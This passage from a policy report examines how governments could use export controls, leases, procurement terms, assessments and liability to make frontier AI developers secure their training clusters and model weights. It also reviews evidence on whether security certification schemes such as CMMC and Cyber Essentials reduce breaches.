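The Trump administration then turned to individual deals. In November 2025 it authorised exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, allowing each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's advanced GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The announcement gave few details, so outsiders could not tell how far the terms protected model weights as well as the chips.

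Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using the same leverage at home. Governments would let a company assemble the chips for a frontier training run only if it accepted oversight, including security requirements. No developer could easily refuse, given how much Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing. But the US government would probably need a new law to control domestic chip purchases, and procurement and cloud defaults are meant to avoid that need.

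#### Federal land and power

President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure set out plans to lease federal sites for large AI data centres and included measures to protect them from physical and cyber threats. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the policy of offering federal land. The Energy Department chose four of its sites that month, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

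A lease has an advantage over a service contract because it covers the buildings and machines themselves. An agency could require secure rooms, inspections and updated controls throughout the lease. The agency's leverage depends on how badly the developer needs the site. If private land with enough electricity is available nearby, the developer will build the cluster there rather than accept a demanding lease.

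#### Intelligence and vetting

Only a government can give developers classified intelligence about foreign attackers or check job applicants against its intelligence files. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They also ranked public-private partnerships on AI security sixth for importance. This suggests government help is worth a lot to developers.

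Agencies could limit threat warnings, intelligence and vetting to developers that have certain security controls. They already need some assurance that a recipient can keep classified information safe. Much stricter conditions could backfire, because developers with weak defences may need warnings most. A sensible compromise would be to give urgent warnings to every developer and reserve detailed intelligence and vetting for those that accept inspections.

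#### Executive Order 14409

The voluntary testing framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

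The order calls for appropriate safeguards on this access, including protections against cyberattacks and insider threats, but it sets no security standard for the cluster where the developer trained the model. It also states that nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. A later Lawfare analysis called the government's overall approach a licensing system in practice. Anthropic had refused to change its terms to keep a Pentagon contract, but it complied when the government could stop it from selling its best products. Export controls gave the government much more leverage than its purchases did, although the government used these controls to restrict models rather than to secure the machines that trained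 them.

### What has moved developers so far

Frontier developers have published more about their security since 2023, but several pressures arrived close together.

| Date | Event | Security content |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework | Stronger protection for weights as models become more dangerous |
| May 2024 | Developers make commitments at the AI Seoul Summit | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights |
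| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its ASL-3 standard | Protection against most non-state attackers |
| June 2025 | Claude receives FedRAMP High authorisation | Protection of the government service |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice | Protection against outside non-state attackers and insiders |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Public explanation of how developers secure unreleased weights |

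#### The developers' own frameworks

The first frameworks came before the European code and the Californian law, so neither can have directly caused them, though developers may have written them partly to influence laws they expected. In these frameworks, developers also committed to less than RAND's upper security levels. Google DeepMind, for example, set a target of SL2. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3.

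Eight months later, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard included two-person approval for some operations and limits on outbound data, both of which also appear in the SL5 draft. It did not cover threats from state programmes that specifically target the company, or from insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights. SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 does not fully meet SL3.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

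These scores are only indirect evidence about training clusters. They cover risk management as a whole, including governance and the search for unknown risks, and they measure what a company has written down.

#### The EU code and SB 53

The European code is the clearer of the two on security. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its security section, developers are to state which attackers they defend against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The section also lists measures for protecting unreleased model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the code in 2025. Meta refused but still has to comply with the Act by other means.

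The AI Act allows fines for these developers of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, with enforcement scheduled to start in August 2026. For a company with $81 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, many times the yearly value of any known Pentagon agreement with a frontier developer. The code is backed by a general law, so its success would not show that procurement conditions alone can achieve the same result.

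SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic earns $1 million in under seven minutes at its October run rate. The law may even encourage vague promises, since they are harder to break. Developers must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

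#### Customers, contracts and the problem of cause

Business customers often ask for certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. They mainly want to protect their own data, so they have little reason to ask how well a developer guards its model weights. The Anthropic dispute suggests these customers pay attention when a government labels a supplier unsafe. A credible public rating of training security might therefore influence more sales than the government accounts for as a buyer.

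Government contracts clearly led developers to secure the services they sell to agencies. It is much harder to tell whether the contracts also made training clusters more secure. Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months after it began supplying Claude Gov and one month before its FedRAMP High approval, while the EU was finishing its code. The most direct explanation is that Anthropic's own framework required ASL-3 for models with certain dangerous capabilities, but the same security staff may well have been preparing for all of these demands at once.

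Comparing developers also does not show how much leverage governments have. Meta did not sign the European code, but it is still subject to the AI Act, sells to the US government and faces many of the same attackers as developers that did. Outsiders also cannot observe how well any company protects its clusters.

### Large incumbents and slower research

Security conditions can favour big companies because many of the costs of meeting them are fixed. A $3 million certification is about 0.004 per cent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, but 30 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year. If the start-up gives up on government work, the large company faces less competition. The government also loses leverage, since the Pentagon's position against Anthropic depended on having other suppliers.

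Belfield replies that governments can apply the strictest rules only to training runs above a very high threshold of computing power. Few companies can afford such runs, and compliance would be a small part of the cost. This works well as long as the most capable models need the most computing power. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make less sense if algorithms improved enough to change that. A smaller company might then train a model worth stealing without reaching the threshold.

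Renting compute can also lower security costs for small developers, because they have fewer controls to pay for if the cloud provider has already secured the building, the hardware and the scheduler. Government contracts could help by letting suppliers reuse the provider's evidence for these controls, as FedRAMP does for cloud services.

Another objection is that conditions slow research. After the government's intervention against Anthropic's models in June, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that this kind of reactive regulation has a "chilling effect", because other developers may hesitate to release models that the government could suddenly block. Trade groups told the California court that their members faced a compliance crisis with no clear guidance. Both complaints are mainly about abrupt, unpredictable action. Publishing a standard and giving developers time to prepare would avoid much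 of that harm, but approvals and isolated networks would still slow researchers down.

A developer with weak security can also lose its lead through theft. Suppose a set of controls delays a year's research by one week, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over a rival. The controls then preserve more of the lead, on average, than they use up if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least four percentage points. These figures are invented, and developers rarely publish how much their controls slow research. An agency negotiating security terms could ask for that information before deciding which measures to require.

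## Checking that suppliers do what they attest

A developer that agrees to a security term may still fail to meet it. The buyer can accept the developer's signed statement, rely on an outside assessor, send government inspectors, or collect technical evidence from the developer's systems.

| Method | Who checks | What they see | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The supplier | Whatever it chooses to examine | Usually once, or once a year | The supplier |
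| Third-party assessment | An outside firm | Documents, interviews and tests within an agreed scope | Every one to three years | The supplier, which hires the firm |
| Government inspection | Public officials | From documents alone to full tests on site | Rarely, at selected suppliers | Taxpayers, plus the supplier's staff time |
| Continuous technical evidence | Software, with people reviewing the results | Settings and logs that the software can reach | Hourly or daily | The supplier, which builds the software |

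The Pentagon has tried hardest to move from self-attestation to third-party assessment. Its scheme, CMMC, covers ordinary contractor IT, but section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build its AI security rules on existing schemes, including CMMC, where feasible.

### What contractors claimed and what inspectors found

Since 2017, a contract clause has required Pentagon contractors that handle controlled unclassified information to follow the standard SP 800-171. The Pentagon still uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements. For eight years it relied mainly on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

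Contractors report a score, which is 110 if they meet every requirement. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by one, three or five points, to a minimum of −203. Under a clause published by the Defense Acquisition Regulations System (2022), the contractor enters its score in a Pentagon database, along with the date when it expects to reach 110. A contractor with gaps could therefore report them honestly and keep working on them.

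The Pentagon's own inspection centre can check a company's score. In a "medium" assessment, inspectors read the company's security plan and related documents. Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* reports that the centre's Nick DelRosso described the aim as making sure "you are likely complying based on what you are saying". In a "high" assessment, inspectors also examine the systems and ask staff to demonstrate the controls. A false plan that is internally consistent could pass a medium assessment but would probably fail a high one.

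In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general examined the systems of ten research contractors and found that all ten violated the NIST standard, CSIS reports. If only half of such contractors had violations, the chance that all ten in a random sample would have them is about one in a thousand. However, a violation can be one missed requirement out of 110, and the inspector general may not have chosen the contractors at random.

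Another of the inspector general's audits, summarised in JD Supra's *Vulnerable Systems*, examined nine contractors and found that companies did not consistently use strong passwords or multifactor login, or fix known network flaws. By late 2023 the inspector general had 24 open recommendations on contractor security. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) lists failure to enforce multifactor login among the most common weaknesses.

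Multifactor login is part of SL1, the lowest level on RAND's scale. These contractors were legally required to use it, yet some did not. Frontier developers have larger security teams and probably do better on such basics, but buyers would also be taking their word on much harder requirements, such as having two people approve every copy of the weights.

### How CMMC was meant to work

CMMC largely left the security requirements as they were and asked contractors to prove that they met them. The Pentagon announced the first version in 2019. Companies objected to its cost and complexity, and the Pentagon later suspended the pilot to write a simpler version, as GAO recorded at the time. That version, finalised in 2024, has three levels:

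- **Level 1** covers basic information about a contract. The company checks itself against 15 simple requirements every year.
- **Level 2** covers controlled unclassified information and the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, either the company or an accredited outside firm does the assessment, which lasts three years.
- **Level 3** covers high-priority programmes that advanced attackers are likely to target. It adds controls from SP 800-172, and government inspectors do the assessment.

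At every level, a company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. At Level 2, a company can put off meeting a limited set of requirements for up to 180 days. The contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) also requires subcontractors to submit their own affirmations and self-assessment results.

The same rule exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, which are products the government buys in the same form as everyone else. A supplier might argue that a standard chatbot subscription qualifies. If the Pentagon reused CMMC for AI without changing this exemption, the requirements might not cover some of the most widely used models.

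The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. In Phase 2, a year later, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an outside firm to win a contract. The firm would have read policies and technical records, interviewed employees and tested some of the controls. Phase 3 would have added the government's Level 3 inspections in 2027, and Phase 4 would have extended CMMC to all covered contracts in 2028.

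### The suspension of Phase 2

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and all later stages of CMMC. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), it blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. Chief information officer Kirsten Davies told reporters that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. She also said that more than 100,000 companies needed assessments from only about 100 assessors, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

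The assessors in that comparison are firms. CSIS counts 92 approved firms and 633 certified individuals in late 2025, which was still too few. If 100,000 companies each needed a certificate every three years, each firm would have to complete about 360 assessments a year, and each certified individual, working alone, about one a week. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned four months earlier that the Pentagon had no documented plan for such a shortage. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of checking.

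The cost argument is weaker because it combines the expense of being assessed with the expense of security itself. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on an initial Level 2 assessment, with roughly $31,000 going to the outside firm and the rest to preparation, paperwork and staff time. The Small Business Administration put total costs as high as $594,000. CSIS explains that the Pentagon's estimate leaves out new systems and security staff because contractors should have had them since 2017. Suspending the outside assessments saves a company some or all of the $102,000, but the company avoids the larger cost of security only if it takes the suspension as permission to stop spending on it.

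The Pentagon also ordered contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from open solicitations "as soon as practicable" and from existing contracts at the next option or scheduled change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors still have to meet SP 800-171, assess themselves and submit to occasional government inspections. Programme managers can also ask for additional protections, as procurement lawyers Ramish and Prince note in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026). An office buying AI could therefore still write its own security terms for a training cluster.

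Opinions on the suspension mostly follow people's interests. Davies said that more than half of those who responded to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the suspension, but many respondents were companies that would have paid for assessments. The Cyber AB, which accredits assessors, told the Pentagon that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and called self-assessment a failed method, though its own role depends on outside assessments. Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, also opposes loosening the standard. She is a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years.

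Davies raised a different objection in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026), that an assessment shows compliance on one date while security changes all the time. This is at least as true of the three-yearly self-assessment that the Pentagon kept as it is of an outside assessment. Her argument supports adding continuous evidence more than removing outside assessors.

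### What the reform task force has proposed

The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *CMMC Pause*, a summary by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, describes the options. The Pentagon could give assessors more consistent guidance, label controlled information more clearly, and clarify which systems need protection. It could also accept work done under other security frameworks, change the deadlines for fixing gaps, and move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting a narrower Phase 2. The Pentagon had not approved any of these changes as of 30 October.

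Hive Systems also reports on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect, and some complained about the price of outside assessments. These answers suggest that much of the burden comes from the security requirements and from unclear scope, and would remain without outside assessments.

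The scope of the requirements would matter for AI too. CSIS describes large contractors demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that hold no controlled information, in case they receive some later. If the terms were vague, an AI developer's lawyers could do the opposite and define the "covered" systems so narrowly that the definition excludes the training cluster.

#### Surveys of contractors

Contractors' own views on how accurate the scores are are mixed. Some of the figures come from companies that profit when contractors worry about compliance, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

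Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubt their self-assessment scores, even though those scores have reached a record high. Kiteworks, which sells secure file transfer, found in *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* that 96 per cent were confident their score would survive scrutiny. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though different groups of contractors may have answered different questions.

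Figures from contractors that had already faced an outside assessor are more useful. In a study reported by MeriTalk, 97 per cent of them had paid for outside help to prepare, and 63 per cent said they passed at the first attempt. The other 37 per cent failed at first or did not say that they passed, even though companies that volunteer early are likely to be better prepared than most. Many of that 37 per cent would presumably have reported that they complied if they had only assessed themselves.

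### The federal software attestation form

Civilian agencies tried self-attestation on a larger scale. After Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered stronger protection for the software that agencies buy. In September 2022 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies in memo M-22-18 to use software only from producers that attested to following NIST's advice on secure development.

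The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final attestation form in March 2024. A company's chief executive or an authorised employee signed it to confirm that the company developed and built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, kept records of where components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. A company that could not confirm a practice could give the agency buying its software a plan for fixing the gap. A company could also submit an assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised firm instead of signing.

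The form had one advantage over FedRAMP for protecting training systems, which was that it covered the place where a company makes its product. An agency could have argued that this included the cluster that trains a model. But the form was based on NIST's general advice, SP 800-218, without the AI supplement that covers weights and training data. A developer could have read "software" as the program that runs the model and signed without thinking about the training cluster.

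In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter system, in which companies would submit machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence and CISA would check them. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, before they could take effect. In January 2026 OMB's memo M-26-05 withdrew M-22-18 and its update. OMB described the old process as unproven and burdensome, and told agencies to choose their own ways of checking suppliers according to risk. Agencies may still ask for the form, but no government-wide rule requires it.

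Nobody seems to have published a comparison of software from companies that signed the form and software from companies that did not, so OMB's word "unproven" is fair. The form was in general use for less than two years, and agencies did not routinely check the answers. It may have led some companies to review their build systems before an executive signed, but it is equally possible that most signers already followed the practices, since NIST had based its advice on existing industry methods.

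### When the supplier pays its assessor

Outside assessors know more than the buyer and have less reason than the supplier to overlook a problem. But the supplier chooses and pays them in both CMMC and FedRAMP. GAO's 2024 review showed that a single FedRAMP assessment can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. An assessor that reports too many failures may lose that business to a more lenient firm.

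This pressure is limited because an assessor that repeatedly misses obvious failures could lose its accreditation, and because FedRAMP reviews the evidence after the assessor has finished. Both safeguards depend on somebody checking the assessors well. In CMMC, the Cyber AB authorises assessment firms, which must satisfy 12 requirements, and the Pentagon's inspection centre assesses the firms' own security. Auditors nevertheless found gaps in how the programme vetted the firms, according to Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*.

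#### Microsoft's government cloud

The non-profit news organisation ProPublica has reported on two cases in which government customers knew less about Microsoft's cloud than the paperwork implied.

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they passed instructions to "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who entered the commands. Some escorts lacked the skills to tell whether a command was harmful. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had mentioned escorts in a security plan it gave the Pentagon, but had not said there that any of the engineers were in China.

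Microsoft replied that its process followed government requirements and that its overseas staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. The agency responsible for the Pentagon's cloud services also said that such experts gave guidance and had no hands-on access. Within days of the first story, Microsoft stopped using teams in China for this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and required an outside audit.

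The second case is FedRAMP's approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government work. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking how the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. They concluded in late 2024 that the documents were too poor to judge the system's overall security. FedRAMP approved it anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because much of the government already used it. ProPublica also reported that assessors hired by Microsoft had told FedRAMP privately that they could not get a full picture.

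Microsoft said it had provided extensive documentation and fixed problems where it could, and it stood by the security of its products. GSA said FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to make their own risk decisions. Neither case proves that an attacker broke in through these weaknesses.

The cases suggest that making assessors independent solves only part of the problem. An honest assessor can still miss what the supplier does not explain, and an agency will find it hard to reject a service it already depends on. Both problems would be at least as severe with a frontier developer, because it has few competitors and its training software changes so often that the documentation soon goes out of date.

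### Liability for a false statement

A signed statement is more reliable if the supplier could lose a lot of money by lying. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for public money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs without asking anyone whether the statement is true may be liable. The falsehood also has to matter to the government's decision to pay. A whistleblower can start the case and receive part of the money recovered.

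In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million for claiming payment while misstating its security. The case did not depend on a breach. MORSECORP had told the Pentagon in January 2021 that its security score was 104 out of 110, but a consultant it hired calculated a score of −142 in July 2022. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena from the Justice Department. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* also describes this delay. The whistleblower received $851,000.

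Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled a similar case for $875,000, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. The government alleged that the score of 98 that the corporation filed did not describe the systems a laboratory used for its Pentagon research. The settlement did not determine liability. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by filing a score that covers its office network but not the cluster where it trains models.

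Ramish and Prince argue that suspending CMMC's outside assessments increases contractors' legal risk, because the government now relies more on their own statements. The suspension may also make false statements harder to find. A consultant told MORSECORP the truth about its compliance, but the government learned of the problem from a whistleblower, not a Pentagon inspector.

The False Claims Act would give the government limited power over a frontier developer. A developer would not be liable for the security of its training cluster unless it had made promises about it. Several developers have also sold their services to agencies for $1 or less, and because damages are three times the government's loss, a $1 loss would yield only $3. The penalties for each false claim, about $14,000 to $28,600 in 2025, would also be small unless there were thousands of claims. Larger contracts, such as the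 Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million, would give the Act more force.

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looks to the history of cybersecurity contracting for lessons for federal purchases of AI. One lesson from the two years since is that there must be enough assessors before rules take effect. The Pentagon had a published standard, a contract clause and a legal penalty, but the shortage of assessors helped stop Phase 2 four months before it was due to begin.

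### Four checks on who can read a checkpoint

Suppose a contract allows only 20 named engineers to read the checkpoints from a training run. Of the 500 accounts on the developer's storage system, five belong to people who left the project and still have access by mistake. The scheduler also runs every job under one shared account that can open any file, so any researcher who can submit a job can read a checkpoint. These numbers are invented, but leftover permissions and powerful shared accounts are common problems.

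With self-attestation, the head of security might read the access policy, ask the storage team whether it follows the policy, and sign. They would be sincere but would miss all five leftover accounts and the scheduler. Legal liability would encourage them to ask for a list of accounts before signing, but it would not help if nobody thought of the scheduler.

An outside assessor would probably ask for evidence. If they checked 25 of the 500 accounts at random, they would have a 77 per cent chance of missing all five leftover ones. Asking for the full list would reveal all five with little extra work. The assessor might still miss the scheduler, because its account appears on the list as a legitimate service. If the agreed scope covered only the main storage system, they would also miss copies of checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring machines or in remote storage.

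A government inspector could expose the scheduler problem in minutes by asking a junior researcher to try to open a checkpoint through an ordinary job. The government can also check the 20 engineers against its intelligence files. But inspectors visit rarely, and few know how training clusters work. If an engineer gave a colleague access the day after a visit, the mistake could last until the next one. The Pentagon's current inspectors would also have no reason to look at checkpoints that contain no government information.

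Software that compared the access list with the 20 approved names every hour would find the five accounts on its first run and any new mistake within an hour. It would not flag the scheduler if whoever wrote the check had put it on the approved list. It would miss a checkpoint on a researcher's laptop, because it examines only the storage it is set up to scan. It would also miss theft by one of the 20 approved engineers, unless it recorded what people read as well as what they may read. An administrator who controlled both the storage and the software could switch the check off or change its results, so the records should go to a separate system that the administrator cannot alter.

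A buyer could combine these methods without paying for a full assessment every year. The developer would supply the hourly record, an outside firm would confirm that the record covers every place checkpoints are stored, and an inspector would occasionally try to read a checkpoint from an ordinary account. The developer might reasonably refuse to send the record to an agency, since a list of everyone who can read its weights would be very useful to a spy. The outside firm could instead examine the record on the developer's premises and report only the exceptions.

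## Evidence that mandates and certification change security

A security requirement can lead a supplier to get a certificate, to change its practices, or to suffer fewer compromises. Studies often treat evidence of one result as evidence of all three. Inspections of Pentagon contractors showed that a company's practices can fall far short of its claims, and even a supplier that changes its practices may be no harder to break into. Researchers can count certificates and survey practices fairly easily, but compromises are harder to measure because they are rarer and many go unnoticed or stay secret.

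There appears to be no published study of whether any mandate or certificate has reduced compromises at AI developers or on training clusters. The available evidence comes from ordinary businesses, hospitals and government agencies.

### Certificates under the British scheme

Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security certificate, has been a condition of some public contracts since 2014. It requires firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire and an outside certification body checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

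The current purchasing rule, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), applies to central departments and health service bodies. It covers contracts in which a supplier handles personal information about citizens or officials, or provides systems for routine government data. Suppliers can either hold a certificate or show that they have equivalent controls. Certificates must be renewed every year, but a company that stops installing updates may fall out of compliance long before then. As with ISO 27001, a supplier can limit the certificate to part of its business.

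The requirement for government contracts led organisations to get certified. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse. The most common main reason for first getting one, given by 35 per cent, was that government contracts required it. The number of certificates issued each month rose from about 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024.

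Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports that 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates were issued in the year to June 2026, 20 per cent more than the year before. About a quarter were for the Plus level, and nearly three-quarters of the basic ones were renewals. Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, so the scheme still reaches very few of them. By April 2023 about 31 per cent of large companies had a certificate, compared with 0.2 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten staff.

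*Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the National Cyber Security Centre, gives a failure rate of 1.1 per cent among applicants for certification. The test may be lenient, or applicants may fix their problems before they submit the questionnaire. The second explanation would mean that the scheme improves security, but we cannot tell from the failure rate alone which is right.

### Whether certified organisations changed their practices

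Pye Tait Consulting asked certificate holders to rate from 1 to 10 how far they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. Average scores ranged from 8.4 for updates, access and configuration to 9.2 for firewalls. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that certification changed very little.

However, people may overestimate what they would have done without the scheme, and some of the follow-up interviews suggest that it did change security. One large business discovered through the scheme that 500 to 600 of its machines were reaching the end of their supported life. Cafcass, the public body that advises English family courts about children's welfare, now installs security patches within 14 days. Of the 53 surveyed organisations that had the broader ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five controls. This suggests that a short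 list of specific requirements can catch problems that a certified management process misses.

The survey has a weak comparison group. Pye Tait Consulting also questioned 516 organisations that had never been certified, mostly by telephone, and only 6 per cent of those it phoned took part. It reached the certificate holders mainly through the firms that had certified them. It adjusted the results for size and region but did not match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones. The two groups were about equally confident in their own security, but that is weak evidence of how secure either group was.

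The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows some of the same organisations from year to year. In 2025 it covered 521 medium and large businesses and 273 charities, chosen largely at random. The share of businesses that said they followed Cyber Essentials rose from 23 to 30 per cent in a year. Some organisations also stopped following standards. Between two interviews, the survey recorded a 31 per cent gain and a 20 per cent loss in adherence to at least one of the main standards.

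These figures are also self-reported, and nobody inspected the systems. Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five controls by the next interview. A survey taken in a single year might therefore find many recently attacked organisations among those with good controls, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

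### The insurance comparison

The government's main evidence that Cyber Essentials reduces compromises comes from insurance claims. British organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get £25,000 of free insurance cover when they certify their whole business. Pye Tait Consulting cites an official figure that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy.

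The UK government now uses a figure of 92 per cent, which Anne W, writing as the NCSC's head of industry assurance in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, attributes to the provider of the free insurance. A minister cited the figure at the scheme's tenth anniversary in October 2024 and said that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security, according to the government's published text of the speech. The NCSC brochure applies the figure to companies that have the controls in place, but Anne W describes a comparison between companies with and without the certificate.

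The comparison does not prove that certification prevented the claims. None of these accounts describes adjusting for differences in size, industry or earlier security. Certified organisations also get their insurance free, whereas the others presumably chose to buy it, perhaps because they expected trouble. A small firm might forget it has a free policy and never claim on it.

#### How selection can create a difference

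Certified firms can have far fewer incidents than uncertified firms even if certification has no effect. Suppose there are 500 careful firms, each with a 2 per cent chance of an incident in a year, and 500 careless firms, each with a 10 per cent chance. Careful firms find certification easy, so 80 per cent of them get a certificate, compared with 20 per cent of careless firms. The expected incident rate would then be 3.6 per cent among certified firms and 8.4 per cent among uncertified firms, although the certificate changes no firm's risk.

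| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400 firms, 8 incidents | 100 firms, 2 incidents |
| Careless firms | 100 firms, 10 incidents | 400 firms, 40 incidents |
| All firms | 500 firms, 18 incidents | 500 firms, 42 incidents |
| Yearly incident rate | 3.6% | 8.4% |

Certified firms have 57 per cent fewer incidents purely because of which firms chose to certify. If a government mistook this difference for the effect of the certificate and required all 1,000 firms to get one, there would still be 60 incidents a year.

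With these incident rates, selection alone could produce a difference of at most 80 per cent, and only if every careful firm certified and no careless firm did. A 92 per cent difference would require a wider gap between careful and careless firms, some distortion in who makes claims, or a real benefit from certification. The five controls are sensible, so certification probably explains some of the difference, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

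#### Two other kinds of evidence

St James's Place, a British wealth manager, asked its whole network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus. The businesses did not volunteer, so this case has less of a selection problem and is closer to a procurement mandate. The NCSC brochure quotes the company's security director as reporting about 80 per cent fewer incidents. However, the company gives no comparison with similar businesses over the same period, and it may have introduced other measures at the same time or changed how it counted incidents.

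Such and colleagues have also tested the controls on paper, in two studies described by Pye Tait Consulting. In the first, from 2015, they took 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet and judged that the five controls would deal with 99 per cent of them. In the second, from 2019, they identified 137 weaknesses that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized companies. The controls dealt fully with 69 per cent of these, partly with 29 per cent, and not at all with 1.5 per cent. Both studies avoid the selection problem, but their results depend on companies applying the controls properly, and they count weaknesses rather than break-ins.

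### Compliance and breaches in American hospitals

American hospitals are unusually good subjects for research on security rules. Federal law requires them to protect patients' records and disclose breaches, so researchers can compare the security measures hospitals took with the breaches they later reported.

Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals, using a statistical method that allows compliance and breaches to affect each other. Compliance affected actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but had no effect in those with mature ones.

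A plausible explanation is that hospitals with capable security teams already do most of what the rules require, so complying means documenting it. Hospitals without such teams learn from the rules what to do. Frontier developers are more like the first group, while many universities and small firms that train models are probably more like the second. A basic mandate may therefore improve security most at organisations whose models are least attractive to a foreign state.

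The study's measure of compliance was weak because it recorded how compliant hospitals believed they were. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011), relied on survey answers from senior IT managers. A manager who has just dealt with a breach may also become more pessimistic about compliance even if nothing else has changed.

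#### Paying hospitals to attest

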